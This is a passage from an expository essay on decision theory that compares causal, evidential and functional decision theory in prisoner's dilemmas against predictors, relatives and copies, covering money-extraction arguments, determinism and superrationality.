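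A causal theorist can reply that the bets don't test Rose's beliefs about dependence. Rose believes throughout that cooperators usually meet cooperation. She sells the bet cheaply because selling it is part of her choice, and under her rule she ignores that correlation when she chooses. On this account, she loses 0.1 because she uses one set of probabilities to bet before her decision and another to make it. That may be a serious problem for CDT, but it isn't evidence that the predictor's move depended on hers.

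### Acts the agent is sure not to perform

Demski's argument applies only to acts that the agent might perform. Suppose Rose thinks she has a 1 percent chance of cooperating. The conditional value of cooperating is still 1.8, but its causal value falls to about 0.22, because she now expects the predictor to have defected. A bet that applies only if she cooperates is worth just 0.01 × 1.58, or about 0.016, so the bookmaker can take very little from her. Maud knows she will defect, so she won't pay anything for such a bet. The causal and evidential theorists agree that defecting will get her 1 and disagree only about cooperating, which she is certain not to do.

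Demski accepts this limit but thinks it matters less than it seems, because real agents are rarely certain what they will do. A decision theory should also give good advice to people who don't always follow it, and defenders of CDT rely on this themselves when they use examples that a consistent follower of either theory could hardly end up in. Critics of the argument answered that the source of the uncertainty matters. If Rose cooperates only when her hand slips, she sells the bet as part of her intended act, which is to defect. In the rare case where she slips, she may still hold the bet, and it may pay. She therefore loses a very small amount most of the time, but not for certain.

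A commenter called Diffractor argued that counterfactual and conditional expectations should sometimes differ, using the example of an agent who can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, which costs 10. She nearly always goes left, and goes right only when a cosmic ray hits her and disrupts her choice. Being hit costs another 1,000. Conditional on going right, she expects −1,010. But deliberately going right would cost her only 10, and it seems sensible to use that number.

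Diffractor then tried to exploit this agent. The bookmaker has to pay her to take the right path, for instance with a bet that costs 1 and returns 12 if she goes right without being hit. But that makes going right her best option, so it is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, and the two expectations no longer differ. Diffractor concluded that Demski's argument works for Death in Damascus but not in general.

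Demski replied that the bets could be too small to change which path is better. He put the chance of a cosmic ray at one in a million. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 if she goes right and is hit. While deciding, she sells it for a tenth of a millionth, losing nine tenths of a millionth. However, an agent who follows EDT and intends to go left would make the same two trades, because the bet is worthless to her if she goes left. This pair of bets therefore doesn't reveal a fault specific to CDT.

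Another commenter thought the agent's model of the world was at fault in the cosmic-ray case. She starts out very confident that she will go left, and then she goes right. If she had reliable beliefs about her own behaviour, she wouldn't treat a deliberate step to the right as a sign of an accident. Others made the same diagnosis of Maud, but here it defends EDT, since on this view the rule is sound and the agent's probabilities are bad. The commenter added that EDT makes the modelling harder, because the agent's beliefs about her act depend on her choice and her choice depends on those beliefs.

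Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* defends CDT against a similar argument from Ahmed by looking at how beliefs change during deliberation. A player can press a button, which costs her $1 if a predictor foresaw that she would press it and wins her $1 if the predictor foresaw that she wouldn't. Afterwards, she can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses the button and then bets, she loses $0.50 whatever the predictor foresaw.

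Ahmed thinks that, with certain beliefs about the prediction, a follower of CDT has to do this. Schwarz replies that she shouldn't keep those beliefs, because as she becomes inclined not to press, she should become more confident that the predictor foresaw it. There are apparently three states of mind in which she would have no reason to keep deliberating. If she has decided to press, she expects to lose $0.50. If she is evenly undecided, she expects to break even, and if she has decided not to press, she expects to gain $0.50. Schwarz favours a form of CDT on which she should end up in the best of these states, so she doesn't press and wins the bet.

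This doesn't help anyone who wants Maud to cooperate. If she became sure that she would cooperate, she would also become sure that the predictor had cooperated, and defecting would then look better by 1. Defection is the only decision she can settle on. Schwarz's version of CDT saves its followers from Ahmed's bets, but they would still defect against predictors.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

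Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, found a simpler way to profit from a follower of CDT. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't take. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

Whichever box he takes has a 25 percent chance of containing $3, so on average it contains $0.75 and he loses $0.25. Under EDT, he should buy neither.

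A follower of CDT reasons from his credences about what the seller has already done. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would take the first box or the second, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would take neither. He then believes the first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. He expects that box to contain at least $1.50 on average, so he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it for $1. He buys it, but once he knows which box he has taken, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

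In a longer version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. But he could have kept all his money by refusing on both days.

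One causal theorist's reply that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough, but the seller only needs to do slightly better than chance. If she is right 60 percent of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then thinks that one of them is worth at least $1.125, while the box he takes contains $0.90 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code could predict its choice perfectly.

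The buyer could toss a coin if he had one that the seller couldn't predict. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer tossing it to taking the box that looks better. And if the seller can see that he is tossing a coin, she can empty both boxes, so tossing it is a bad idea even under CDT.

Another reply is that CDT often recommends different things at different times, and that this isn't a flaw. Maud would reasonably pay for the pill before her scan and refuse it afterwards, because it could affect the prediction only before the scan. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't think the buyer has a similar reason. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over it on Monday than on Tuesday. He evaluates Tuesday's purchase differently on the two days only because on Monday it is a future act that he can predict, and on Tuesday it is the act he is choosing.

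A causal theorist might instead change the theory. If the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday, he refuses to pay the $0.20, but this doesn't help him when the boxes are the only offer. He does better if he considers several probability distributions over the predictions instead of one, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is. If he judges each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys neither box.

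Someone who adopted this cautious version of CDT would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect against a predicting cooperator. Defecting is better by 1 under every distribution, so her caution doesn't change her choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their single offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and it gives causal theorists a strong reason to revise the theory. But since they can revise it in this way and still defect, the example doesn't show that Maud was wrong to defect.

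The buyer's loss doesn't show that he has a false belief. He and an evidential theorist agree about the seller's accuracy, and both would forecast that whichever box he takes will probably be empty. He loses money because he follows CDT and so sets that forecast aside when he chooses.

### Whether causal beliefs guide choice or follow from it

A critic who says that Maud's belief about dependence is false needs to explain what would make it true. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, approach this by asking why causation and rational action go together. Normally, if one thing causes another, doing the first is a sensible way to get the second. On what they call the objectivist view, the causal connection makes the act sensible. On the subjectivist view, which they favour, when we call something a cause, we mean that it would be rational to use it to bring about the effect.

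People usually don't need to choose between these views, but a case from Gallow's paper shows how they can lead to different conclusions. A child and her sister each have a gift from Santa under the tree. One gift contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle with news from the future tells the child that the gift she will put a sticker on contains the toy. The philosopher Roberts argues that putting the sticker on her own gift is a rational way to get the toy, and infers that doing so would cause Santa to have given her the toy. Gallow assumes that the sticker has no effect on what Santa did, so on his version of CDT it doesn't matter which gift she puts it on. Roberts reasons from what is rational to what causes what, and Gallow reasons in the opposite direction.

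Price and Liu develop their argument from an example Michael Dummett published in 1954. Dummett imagined saying "Click!" before opening each envelope and finding, over several months, that none of them contained a bill. He thought it would be rational to go on saying it if he could find no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. He saves tuppence by keeping quiet, whatever is in the envelope, but he has never found a bill after paying.

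In 1954 Dummett called the link between the word and the contents "quasi-causation", because he thought that real causes couldn't come after their effects. By 1964 he was willing to call it causation. His view of what to do stayed the same, but the new term affects what CDT recommends. If saying "Click!" causes the envelope not to contain a bill, he should pay under CDT too.

Price and Liu argue that this presents causal theorists with a dilemma. If the theorists say that Maud's move can't have affected the predictor's because causes never come after their effects, they have to explain why a rule about the order of events should determine what it is rational to do, when people who ignore it do better. If they instead decide what counts as a cause by asking what it is rational to do, they can't use causal facts to defend defecting, because they would already have to know that defecting is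 rational. Price and Liu make the same point about counterfactuals. Maud says she would have got 0 by cooperating, and her critic says she would have got 2. She can't assume that her version is the one that matters for choice.

If subjectivists are right, the belief diagnosis and the rule diagnosis of Maud are the same. On their view, to say that the predictor's cooperation depended on hers is to say that it was rational for her to cooperate in order to get it. Nobody could then correct her belief about dependence without also settling how she should choose, or accept the belief and criticise only the rule. For an objectivist, the two diagnoses remain separate, because someone could accept all the causal facts and still think that CDT uses them wrongly.

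Price and Liu support their view with a comparison to chance. Normally, someone who knows a coin is fair should be 50 percent confident that it will land heads. But suppose a reliable crystal ball shows it landing tails. David Lewis thought that the coin was still fair but that one should ignore the chance here. Ned Hall thought the chance itself must be unusual. They disagreed about what to call a chance, but neither would have bet on heads at even odds. Price and Liu think a causal theorist who defects against a reliable predictor is like someone who accepts that bet because the coin is fair.

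A causal theorist can reply that the two cases differ. The coin lands tails, so the person who bet on heads would have done better to refuse the bet, whereas Maud did better by defecting than she would have by cooperating, because her opponent defected. Price and Liu would answer that this again assumes her version of the counterfactual. But the coin example doesn't depend on a disputed counterfactual, since everyone can see that the bet lost. The comparison is therefore most convincing to people who already think Maud should use her own act as evidence when choosing.

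### When the past settles the choice

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment keeps the objectivist view of causation but thinks causal theorists misapply it. According to Kment, an agent should hold fixed everything her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature, and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it.

A bet that Ahmed devised shows why this matters. A woman is certain that determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, with these results:

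| | The past and the laws settle that she keeps it down | They settle that she raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm is better in both columns, and she can't affect the past or the laws, so standard versions of CDT tell her to raise it. But the past and the laws must have settled what she does, so she loses $1 if she raises it and gains $1 if she keeps it down. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down. To expect $10, she would have to imagine raising her arm when facts she can't change rule it out.

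Kment's approach gives a more careful version of the short table. Maud may leave out an outcome if it contradicts facts that she can't affect, but not merely because she is certain that it won't happen. The resulting theory is a mixture of EDT and CDT:

U(A) = w × (the value of A under EDT) + (1 − w) × (the value of A under CDT)

The agent calculates the evidential value assuming that facts beyond her influence settle whether she does A, and the causal value assuming that they don't. The weight w is her credence that these facts settle whether she does A, given that they allow it.

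Suppose that Rose's predictor is right nine times in ten whether or not the past settles her act, and that she is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If she is certain that the past settles her act, she uses the evidential values, 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, and cooperates. If she is certain that it doesn't, she uses the causal values, 1 and 2, and defects. If her credence that it does is 0.5, the weight w on the evidential values is only one third, because assuming that the facts allow her to cooperate rules out the cases in which they settle that she defects. Cooperating is then worth about 1.27 and defecting about 1.73. She should cooperate only if her credence that the past settles her act is above 10/13, or about 0.77.

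On Kment's view, the predictor's record doesn't determine whether people should cooperate. They should defect if their choices were still open, even if the predictor is right every time, and cooperate if the past had settled their choices, even if it is right only nine times in ten.

This leads to an abrupt change. Suppose Rose thinks that the past makes one of her acts 99 percent likely, then 99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent. Defecting remains better by 1 in each case. But if she comes to think that the past settles her act completely, cooperating becomes better by 0.6. Kment replies that her credence that the predictor has cooperated, given that the facts allow her to cooperate, changes just as abruptly. That explains the jump, but it is still hard to believe that so much should depend on a distinction that Rose could never detect by playing. Ahmed's complaint about infallible predictors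 applies here too.

Other philosophers have tried to deal with determinism while still recommending defection. Sandgren and Williamson propose that an agent ignore outcomes she is certain would break the laws of nature, and they want to keep the causal answer in every Newcomb problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory can. James Joyce argues that if the past has settled what someone will do, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should deliberate on the assumption that it hasn't. Kment disagrees, because the past might settle what she does by settling that she genuinely decides to do it. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers a related dilemma of Elga's by treating the laws as a kind of predictor and letting the agent's credences shift as she decides.

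On Kment's theory, Maud could defect because her rule is wrong or because one of her beliefs is false. If she defects because defecting is better in both columns, even though she is certain that the past settles her act, her rule is wrong. If she follows Kment's rule but defects because she wrongly thinks her choice is still open, her belief is false. She could be wrong about whether the past and the laws of nature leave her more than one possible act even if she knew everything about how often the predictor is right.

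## The evidential case for cooperating and the beliefs it rests on

A player who follows EDT doesn't have to know whether the past has settled her choice, or what her choice can cause. She needs to know how likely her opponent is to have cooperated if she cooperates, and how likely if she defects. Suppose a predictor is right about her with probability p, whichever she does. Then

value of cooperating = pR + (1 − p)S

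value of defecting = pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating is better when p(R − P) is greater than (1 − p)(T − S), which means when

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

R − P is her gain from cooperating if the predictor is right about her whether she cooperates or defects. T − S is her gain from defecting if it is wrong in both cases. If T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, these gains are 1 and 3, so p has to exceed 3/4. In Lewis's example, T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is $0. The gains are then $999,000 and $1,001,000, and the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005.

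Lewis wrote the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the game used here, defecting adds 1 and the opponent's cooperation adds 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is again 3/4. His version uses the average of a predictor's accuracy about cooperators and its accuracy about defectors, so it also covers predictors that recognise one kind of player better than the other.

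That average can differ greatly from a predictor's overall record. In a town where nine people in ten cooperate, a predictor could expect cooperation from everyone and be right nine times in ten. But it would be right about all the cooperators and none of the defectors, which is an average of 0.5. Under EDT, Rose should defect against it and collect 3. If she cooperates because she has heard only that it is right nine times in ten, she has wrongly inferred that it would be just as accurate if she defected.

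Two players who both follow EDT can also disagree about what to do because they estimate the predictor's accuracy differently. Suppose Vera thinks the predictor is right eight times in ten, and Ruth thinks seven. For Vera, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. For Ruth the values are reversed, so she defects. If Vera is right, Ruth would have done better on average by cooperating. As with Joan, her rule isn't at fault. Even her estimate may have been reasonable, since a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time will score seven or less in about a third of all runs of ten games. Unlike Maud's dispute with her critics, this one would end if Ruth watched enough games. With Lewis's dollars, both players would cooperate, because both estimates are far above 0.5005.

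### Superrationality

A player who faces another person has no record of predictions. In the argument from symmetry, she infers that they will make the same choice because both are rational. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) credits Anatol Rapoport with what may be the earliest version of this argument.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, arrived at the argument independently and called players who reason in this way superrational. If the game has a rational answer, all ideal reasoners will find it, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So they will either all cooperate or all defect, and since each prefers the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation to the 1 from mutual defection, they cooperate. Besides being rational, each must rely on the others to be rational and to rely on everyone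 in the same way. Choosing at random wouldn't help them. If both players cooperate with probability x, each expects 2x² + 3x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², which equals 1 + x and is highest when x = 1.

Hofstadter knew that this sounds like sympathetic magic, and he replied with an example in which sealed envelopes hold other people's answers to the division problem. Someone who has written 49 checks her working and changes her answer to 39. She now expects to find 39 in the envelopes, but she doesn't think their contents have changed. Hofstadter thinks a player who reasons her way from defecting to cooperating should revise her expectations about her opponent in the same way.

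A causal theorist can agree that rational players choose alike, since on the causal view they both defect. But if rationality requires defection, Rose's cooperating would show that she wasn't fully rational, and a rational opponent would still defect. "We are both rational, so we will choose alike" therefore supports cooperation only with the further premise that whatever might lead Rose to cooperate would lead her opponent to cooperate too. Suppose Rose is certain that her opponent will defect if she defects. Then she should cooperate only if she is more than 50 percent confident that her opponent will cooperate if she cooperates.

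Senci and Tohmé (2021), in *Similarity as an Extension of Symmetry and its Application to Superrationality*, note that people who defend cooperation usually add an assumption of this kind. Senci and Tohmé count two players as similar if the payoffs stay the same when their names are swapped and, if necessary, their moves relabelled. Any two people who play Rose's game pass this test, however differently they think, so symmetrical payoffs can't supply the missing premise. Senci and Tohmé also suggest that superrational players lack agency, because they can't ask what would happen if they alone acted differently. Hofstadter partly accepts this, saying that his problem called for reasoning and didn't really allow a choice.

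The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that an opponent can differ from the player in height, hair colour and taste in food, as long as they both decide about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. The post holds that stipulating that both are rational guarantees this. A commenter added that the players must also have common knowledge of the similarity. Otherwise someone could claim to share a cooperator's decision theory and then defect. Lewis pointed out that partners may also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality, and under EDT that is just as good a reason to cooperate.

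### A stranger, a relative and a copy

Hofstadter tried his argument on twenty friends. Each sent him one move, which he played against the moves of the other nineteen for $5, $3, $1 or nothing. At those payoffs the threshold is 5/7, or about 71 percent. He hoped everyone would cooperate and expected most to, but fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. In 106 of the 190 pairs of players, or 56 percent, both players made the same move, which is about what one would expect if each had decided independently with a 30 percent chance of cooperating.

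One of the friends, Scott Buresh, used himself as evidence. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then treated the others' moves as fixed and defected. Hofstadter thought Buresh should have treated his final decision as typical too.

How much a player's own decision should count as evidence about the other player's depends on what she already knows. Suppose Rose plays a stranger and considers every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If she regards herself as an ordinary member of the population, her own move is a sample of one. Laplace's rule of succession then implies that her credence that the stranger cooperates should be 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. The stranger's move therefore predicts hers with an accuracy of 2/3, which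 is too low to favor cooperation at payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 but easily high enough with Lewis's dollars.

The more strangers she has seen play, the less she learns about the next one from her own choice. After she has seen n people, the gap between the two credences shrinks to 1/(n + 3), which is about 0.05 for eighteen people. To cooperate, she needs a gap of more than 0.5 in the usual game and more than 0.001 with Lewis's dollars, so even with his dollars she should stop cooperating once she has seen about a thousand people.

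A close relative may be a better replica, but people can be close without deciding alike. Hofstadter sent identical letters to a husband and wife at the same address. The husband cooperated and the wife defected, the reverse of what Hofstadter had predicted. One couple proves little, but a player might overestimate how similar a relative is to her. Affection gives her a reason to cooperate because she cares about her relative's payoff, and she may mistake that affection for evidence that they will decide alike. Under EDT, she should cooperate if she thinks her sister would match her eight times in ten whichever move she made, but defect if she thinks her sister would match her only seven times in ten.

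She also can't hope to exploit her sister, because they are alike. Hofstadter compares this to a music lover who can attend only one of two concerts and wishes a friend with identical tastes would go to the other and report back. The friend will want to attend the same concert as the music lover, for the same reasons.

The evidential case is strongest when Rose plays against an exact copy of herself in an identical room. They will almost certainly make the same move, so cooperating is worth nearly 2 and defecting little more than 1. Rose should cooperate even if small differences in what the two have seen that day led them to different moves one time in five.

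### Players who know their own inclinations

In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) draws the prisoner's dilemma as a causal diagram with an arrow from a set of common causes to each player's decision and no arrow between the decisions. A player who knew the state of the common causes would learn nothing more about her opponent's decision from her own. The common causes would then be said to "screen off" one decision from the other.

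Suppose Rose and her opponent had the same upbringing, which was equally likely to be trusting or suspicious. People with a trusting upbringing cooperate nine times in ten, and people with a suspicious one cooperate one time in ten. If Rose doesn't know which kind they had, her cooperating is evidence that it was trusting. Her credence that the opponent cooperates is then 0.82 if she cooperates and 0.18 if she defects. Cooperating has an expected value of 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so under EDT she should cooperate.

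Now suppose she remembers her childhood. If it was trusting, the chance that her opponent cooperates is 0.9 whatever she does, so she expects 2.8 from defecting and 1.8 from cooperating. If it was suspicious, the chance is 0.1, and she expects 1.2 from defecting and 0.2 from cooperating. She should defect in both cases. She is using the same decision rule as before but now knows more about herself.

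This objection is serious against cooperating with strangers and relatives, because people usually know a good deal about their own inclinations. It is weaker against cooperating with an exact copy. Suppose Rose knows that her inclinations give her a 0.9 probability of cooperating. A sister who shares those inclinations, but whose decision is otherwise independent, will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever Rose does. But a copy that also goes through every remaining step of Rose's deliberation will still make the same choice she does.

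Ellery Eells argued that the objection applies far more widely. He thought a common cause could influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. She knows these, so her choice should give her no further evidence about what the predictor or twin has done. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls this the metatickle defence, after an imagined tickle from which a player could infer what the predictor had done. Eells was defending EDT. He and Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory, thought that defecting was right and wanted EDT to recommend it.

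Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replies with a case from Bas van Fraassen in which people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. Suppose two prisoners know their own minds and both choose to defect. Occasionally they slip and cooperate by accident, but neither ever slips alone. Rose now learns nothing about her opponent from her choice, but she still does from her act. If she cooperates, she has slipped, so her opponent has slipped too and she will get 2. If she defects, she will get 1. Because their acts are again correlated, EDT again favours cooperating, which Armendt considers the wrong answer.

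Eells and Elliott Sober answered that a rational agent should expect her slips to be random. If she thinks her act will fit the correlation however she deliberates, her problem isn't one for decision theory. Armendt accepts this for the extreme case, but argues that if slips are rare, Rose's deliberation nearly always determines what she does, so she still needs good advice. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, doubts that such shared slips are plausible. A stroke or a secretly administered drug could stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision, but it would be strange to expect the other to have a stroke at the same time. Sobel still thinks the case counts, because it is possible. Shared slips would also be less far-fetched in two machines with the same manufacturing fault.

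Brian Skyrms found a different problem, which arises as a player becomes more certain of what she will do. Let x be Rose's credence that she will cooperate. Suppose the gap between her two credences about the opponent is 3.2x(1 − x), so that it is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided and falls smoothly to 0 as she becomes certain either way. Under EDT, cooperating looks better only while the gap is above 0.5, which is when x lies between about 0.19 and 0.81. If she starts undecided, x rises until it reaches about 0.81. Above that, defecting looks better, so x falls back. Her credence that she will cooperate therefore settles at about 0.81, and she never fully decides to.

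Huttegger replies that the player has no reason to stop thinking there. If her choice would still tell her something about the opponent, she has more to find out about herself. As she finds it out, her choice stops telling her anything about the opponent, even while she is undecided, and she goes on to defect. EDT and CDT then conflict only if she believes that her choice depends on something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. Huttegger says that a player without this belief acts with "integrity".

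This is the best evidentialist reply to Armendt, because it explains what is odd about his prisoners, namely that they regard their own acts partly as an observer would. It leaves open Lewis's objection, which Huttegger quotes, that a decision theory should also advise people who know themselves imperfectly. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best version of each theory with the best version of the other. He also grants that it isn't irrational to believe a predictor knows more about one's choices than one can learn by reflection. A player facing a brain scanner might well believe this, and EDT can then still recommend cooperating. A player who doesn't believe it may follow EDT correctly and defect against a good predictor without having any false belief about the predictor's accuracy.

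### Good news and good results

Causal theorists also object to EDT when the correlation is real and the player can't screen it off. Lewis wrote that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one. Armendt separates two kinds of preference. Rose might prefer to learn that she had cooperated, because it would mean that her opponent probably had too, and still prefer to defect. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* accepts managing news as such, but argues that followers of EDT manage the wrong kind because they don't separate out good news about what nature has already provided.

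Altair illustrates the complaint with an imagined parasite that makes people fond of cats and also gives some of them unpleasant symptoms. Loving cats doesn't cause the symptoms. But if the symptoms are a hundred times as bad as loving cats is good, an agent who follows EDT should give cats up once loving them raises her credence in the symptoms by more than one percentage point. Giving them up would provide better news about her health without improving it.

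Sobel describes a woman in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the cinema flashes a signal on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn. She also believes that she will almost certainly go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences her. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn. Under EDT she should go, and she becomes surer of finding popcorn as she becomes surer that she is going. Sobel thinks she should obviously stay in her seat.

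An evidential theorist can answer both cases by questioning the beliefs. The parasite makes people love cats, so cat lovers are more likely to have it, but someone who avoids cats after an expected-value calculation is no less likely to have it than she was before. If the woman in the cinema goes for popcorn because of a calculation, the signal didn't cause her trip, so the trip is poor evidence that there is any popcorn. In both cases the agent has applied a correlation to a kind of choice that it doesn't cover. A good predictor also foresees choices that people make by calculating, so Rose can't dismiss its accuracy in this way, and neither can a causal theorist who wants to show that she has made an error of belief.

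Leslie (1991) offers a more direct answer for exact copies. If a person's double in the other half of the universe must do whatever he does, he can have a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it guarantees that things get done just as well as real causation does. On this view, someone who cooperates with her copy secures the copy's cooperation as well as gaining evidence of it. But this answer depends on the guarantee, so it doesn't cover a stranger who matches Rose 76 percent of the time. Under EDT, she should cooperate with the stranger as well as with the copy.

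### Overestimating similarity

Suppose Grace follows EDT and believes that a stranger will match her with probability 0.8, when the true figure is 0.6. She cooperates and expects a payoff of 1.6. People in her position average 1.2 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting. If she had followed CDT, the same overestimate would not have affected her payoff, because she would have defected whatever she believed about the stranger.

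CDT's immunity to mistakes about similarity is an advantage only if similarity doesn't matter to the choice, and the two theories disagree about whether it does. A better practical argument for caution is that similarity is hard to measure, and when the threshold is as low as 0.5005, raising an estimate from 0.50 to 0.51 is enough to change the decision.

Hofstadter's mistake about his friends was like Grace's. If he had joined the game and cooperated with all twenty, he would have earned $18, compared with $44 for defecting. He could have kept his view that people who reason alike should cooperate and still defected once he knew how differently his friends reasoned.

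Grace was careless if she had evidence of the true figure and ignored it, and unlucky if she had none. An evidential critic will say she should have estimated better, while a causal critic will say she shouldn't have used the estimate at all. If the true figure had been 0.9, the evidential critic would have no complaint, but the causal critic would still object to her using the estimate.

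## Functional and updateless decision theory

Grace's estimate covered every reason why a stranger might match her. A follower of FDT has to sort these reasons, because when she chooses, she can count on a match that comes from the same reasoning but not on one that comes only from a shared gene or mood.

### What changes and what stays the same

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the reasoning as steps that a person or a machine could follow. The agent starts with a model of the world that includes a variable for the output of her own decision procedure in her present situation. She doesn't know its value yet. The model also shows what depends on that variable, much as a causal diagram shows what depends on an event. For each act, she does the following:

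1. She sets the variable to that act.
2. She changes everything that depends on the variable, including her own move.
3. She leaves everything else as it was.
4. She calculates her expected payoff.

She then performs the act with the highest result. A follower of CDT differs at the first step, because she sets the variable for her physical move instead. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(...) means setting a variable and following only its consequences. The two values are then

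under CDT: U(A) = E(u | do(my move = A))

under FDT: U(A) = E(u | do(my procedure's output = A))

When Rose plays her twin, both moves depend on the output of one procedure, so the second step changes both. She therefore compares a payoff of 2 if both cooperate with a payoff of 1 if both defect. She holds fixed the payoffs, the two rooms and whatever in the past made the twins alike.

When Rose faces a predicting cooperator, the second step changes what the predictor's model of her does, and therefore the predictor's move. If the model is right nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. Rose thinks only that her brain and the predictor's model are computing the same thing. She doesn't have to believe that her move sends a signal into the past.

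Against an unconditional cooperator, the second step changes only the agent's own move, so she defects. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* states the general rule that FDT and CDT always agree if an agent's own act is the only thing that depends on her decision procedure.

So far FDT gives the same numbers as EDT, but the two differ if an opponent cooperates only with people who have a certain gene. Suppose that nine in ten cooperators have it and one in ten defectors do, and that Rose doesn't know whether she has it. Under EDT, cooperating is again worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. Under FDT, her credence that she has the gene is the same whichever option she considers, because a gene isn't a model of anyone's reasoning, and so she defects.

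A follower of EDT might escape this example by learning more about her own inclinations, as in the metatickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer another case. An honest and accurate predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. Under EDT she pays, even if she knows her own mind perfectly, because once she has the letter, paying means that she has no termites. Under FDT she refuses, because a habit of paying would affect which letters she received but not whether she had termites.

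### The fault in CDT's counterfactuals

On this view, a follower of CDT goes wrong by imagining that her move changes while the behaviour of her decision procedure stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is 7336. If the predictor is perfect, she has to imagine that it makes a mistake about this choice.

They support the diagnosis with another version of the man in Damascus. He values survival at $1,000,000, and for $1 he can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Tossing it would give him an even chance of surviving, and he believes he will certainly die without it. But when he evaluates staying or fleeing under CDT, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so at least one of the two cities seems to offer an even chance already. The coin seems to add nothing, so he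 doesn't buy it, and he dies.

A follower of FDT could share all his factual beliefs and still buy the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore blame the scenarios he considers when choosing, and they count the error as a fault of CDT because CDT specifies those scenarios. They also reject Maud's appeal to dominance. She compares her acts while holding the prediction fixed. If she instead held fixed the relation between prediction and act, switching from cooperation to defection would make her worse off. Each theory has its own version of dominance, so we can't use dominance to choose between them.

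The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal, recommended major revisions, and published his objections after the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he denies that CDT requires anything impossible. He would say that when we imagine Maud cooperating, we imagine that her procedure outputs "cooperate" and that the predictor got it wrong, which is possible if the predictor is fallible. This is a good answer to the calculator comparison, but it doesn't explain why the man should turn down the coin. Schwarz thinks that CDT, properly spelled out, gives no bad advice in such cases.

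### Two copies of one program

The case for FDT is strongest when the twins are computer programs. In a well-known version of the dilemma, a deterministic program is copied, and the two copies are placed too far apart for any signal to pass between them before they choose. Both receive exactly the same inputs, including a whiteboard and two buttons, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each wants money only for itself.

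Before it presses a button, the program can test its connection to its twin by writing a word on its whiteboard. The same word will appear on its twin's whiteboard. If someone offers it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it will fail, however elaborate its plan. So it can put any word it likes on the distant whiteboard by writing that word on its own, and it can have its twin press "cooperate" by pressing "cooperate" itself.

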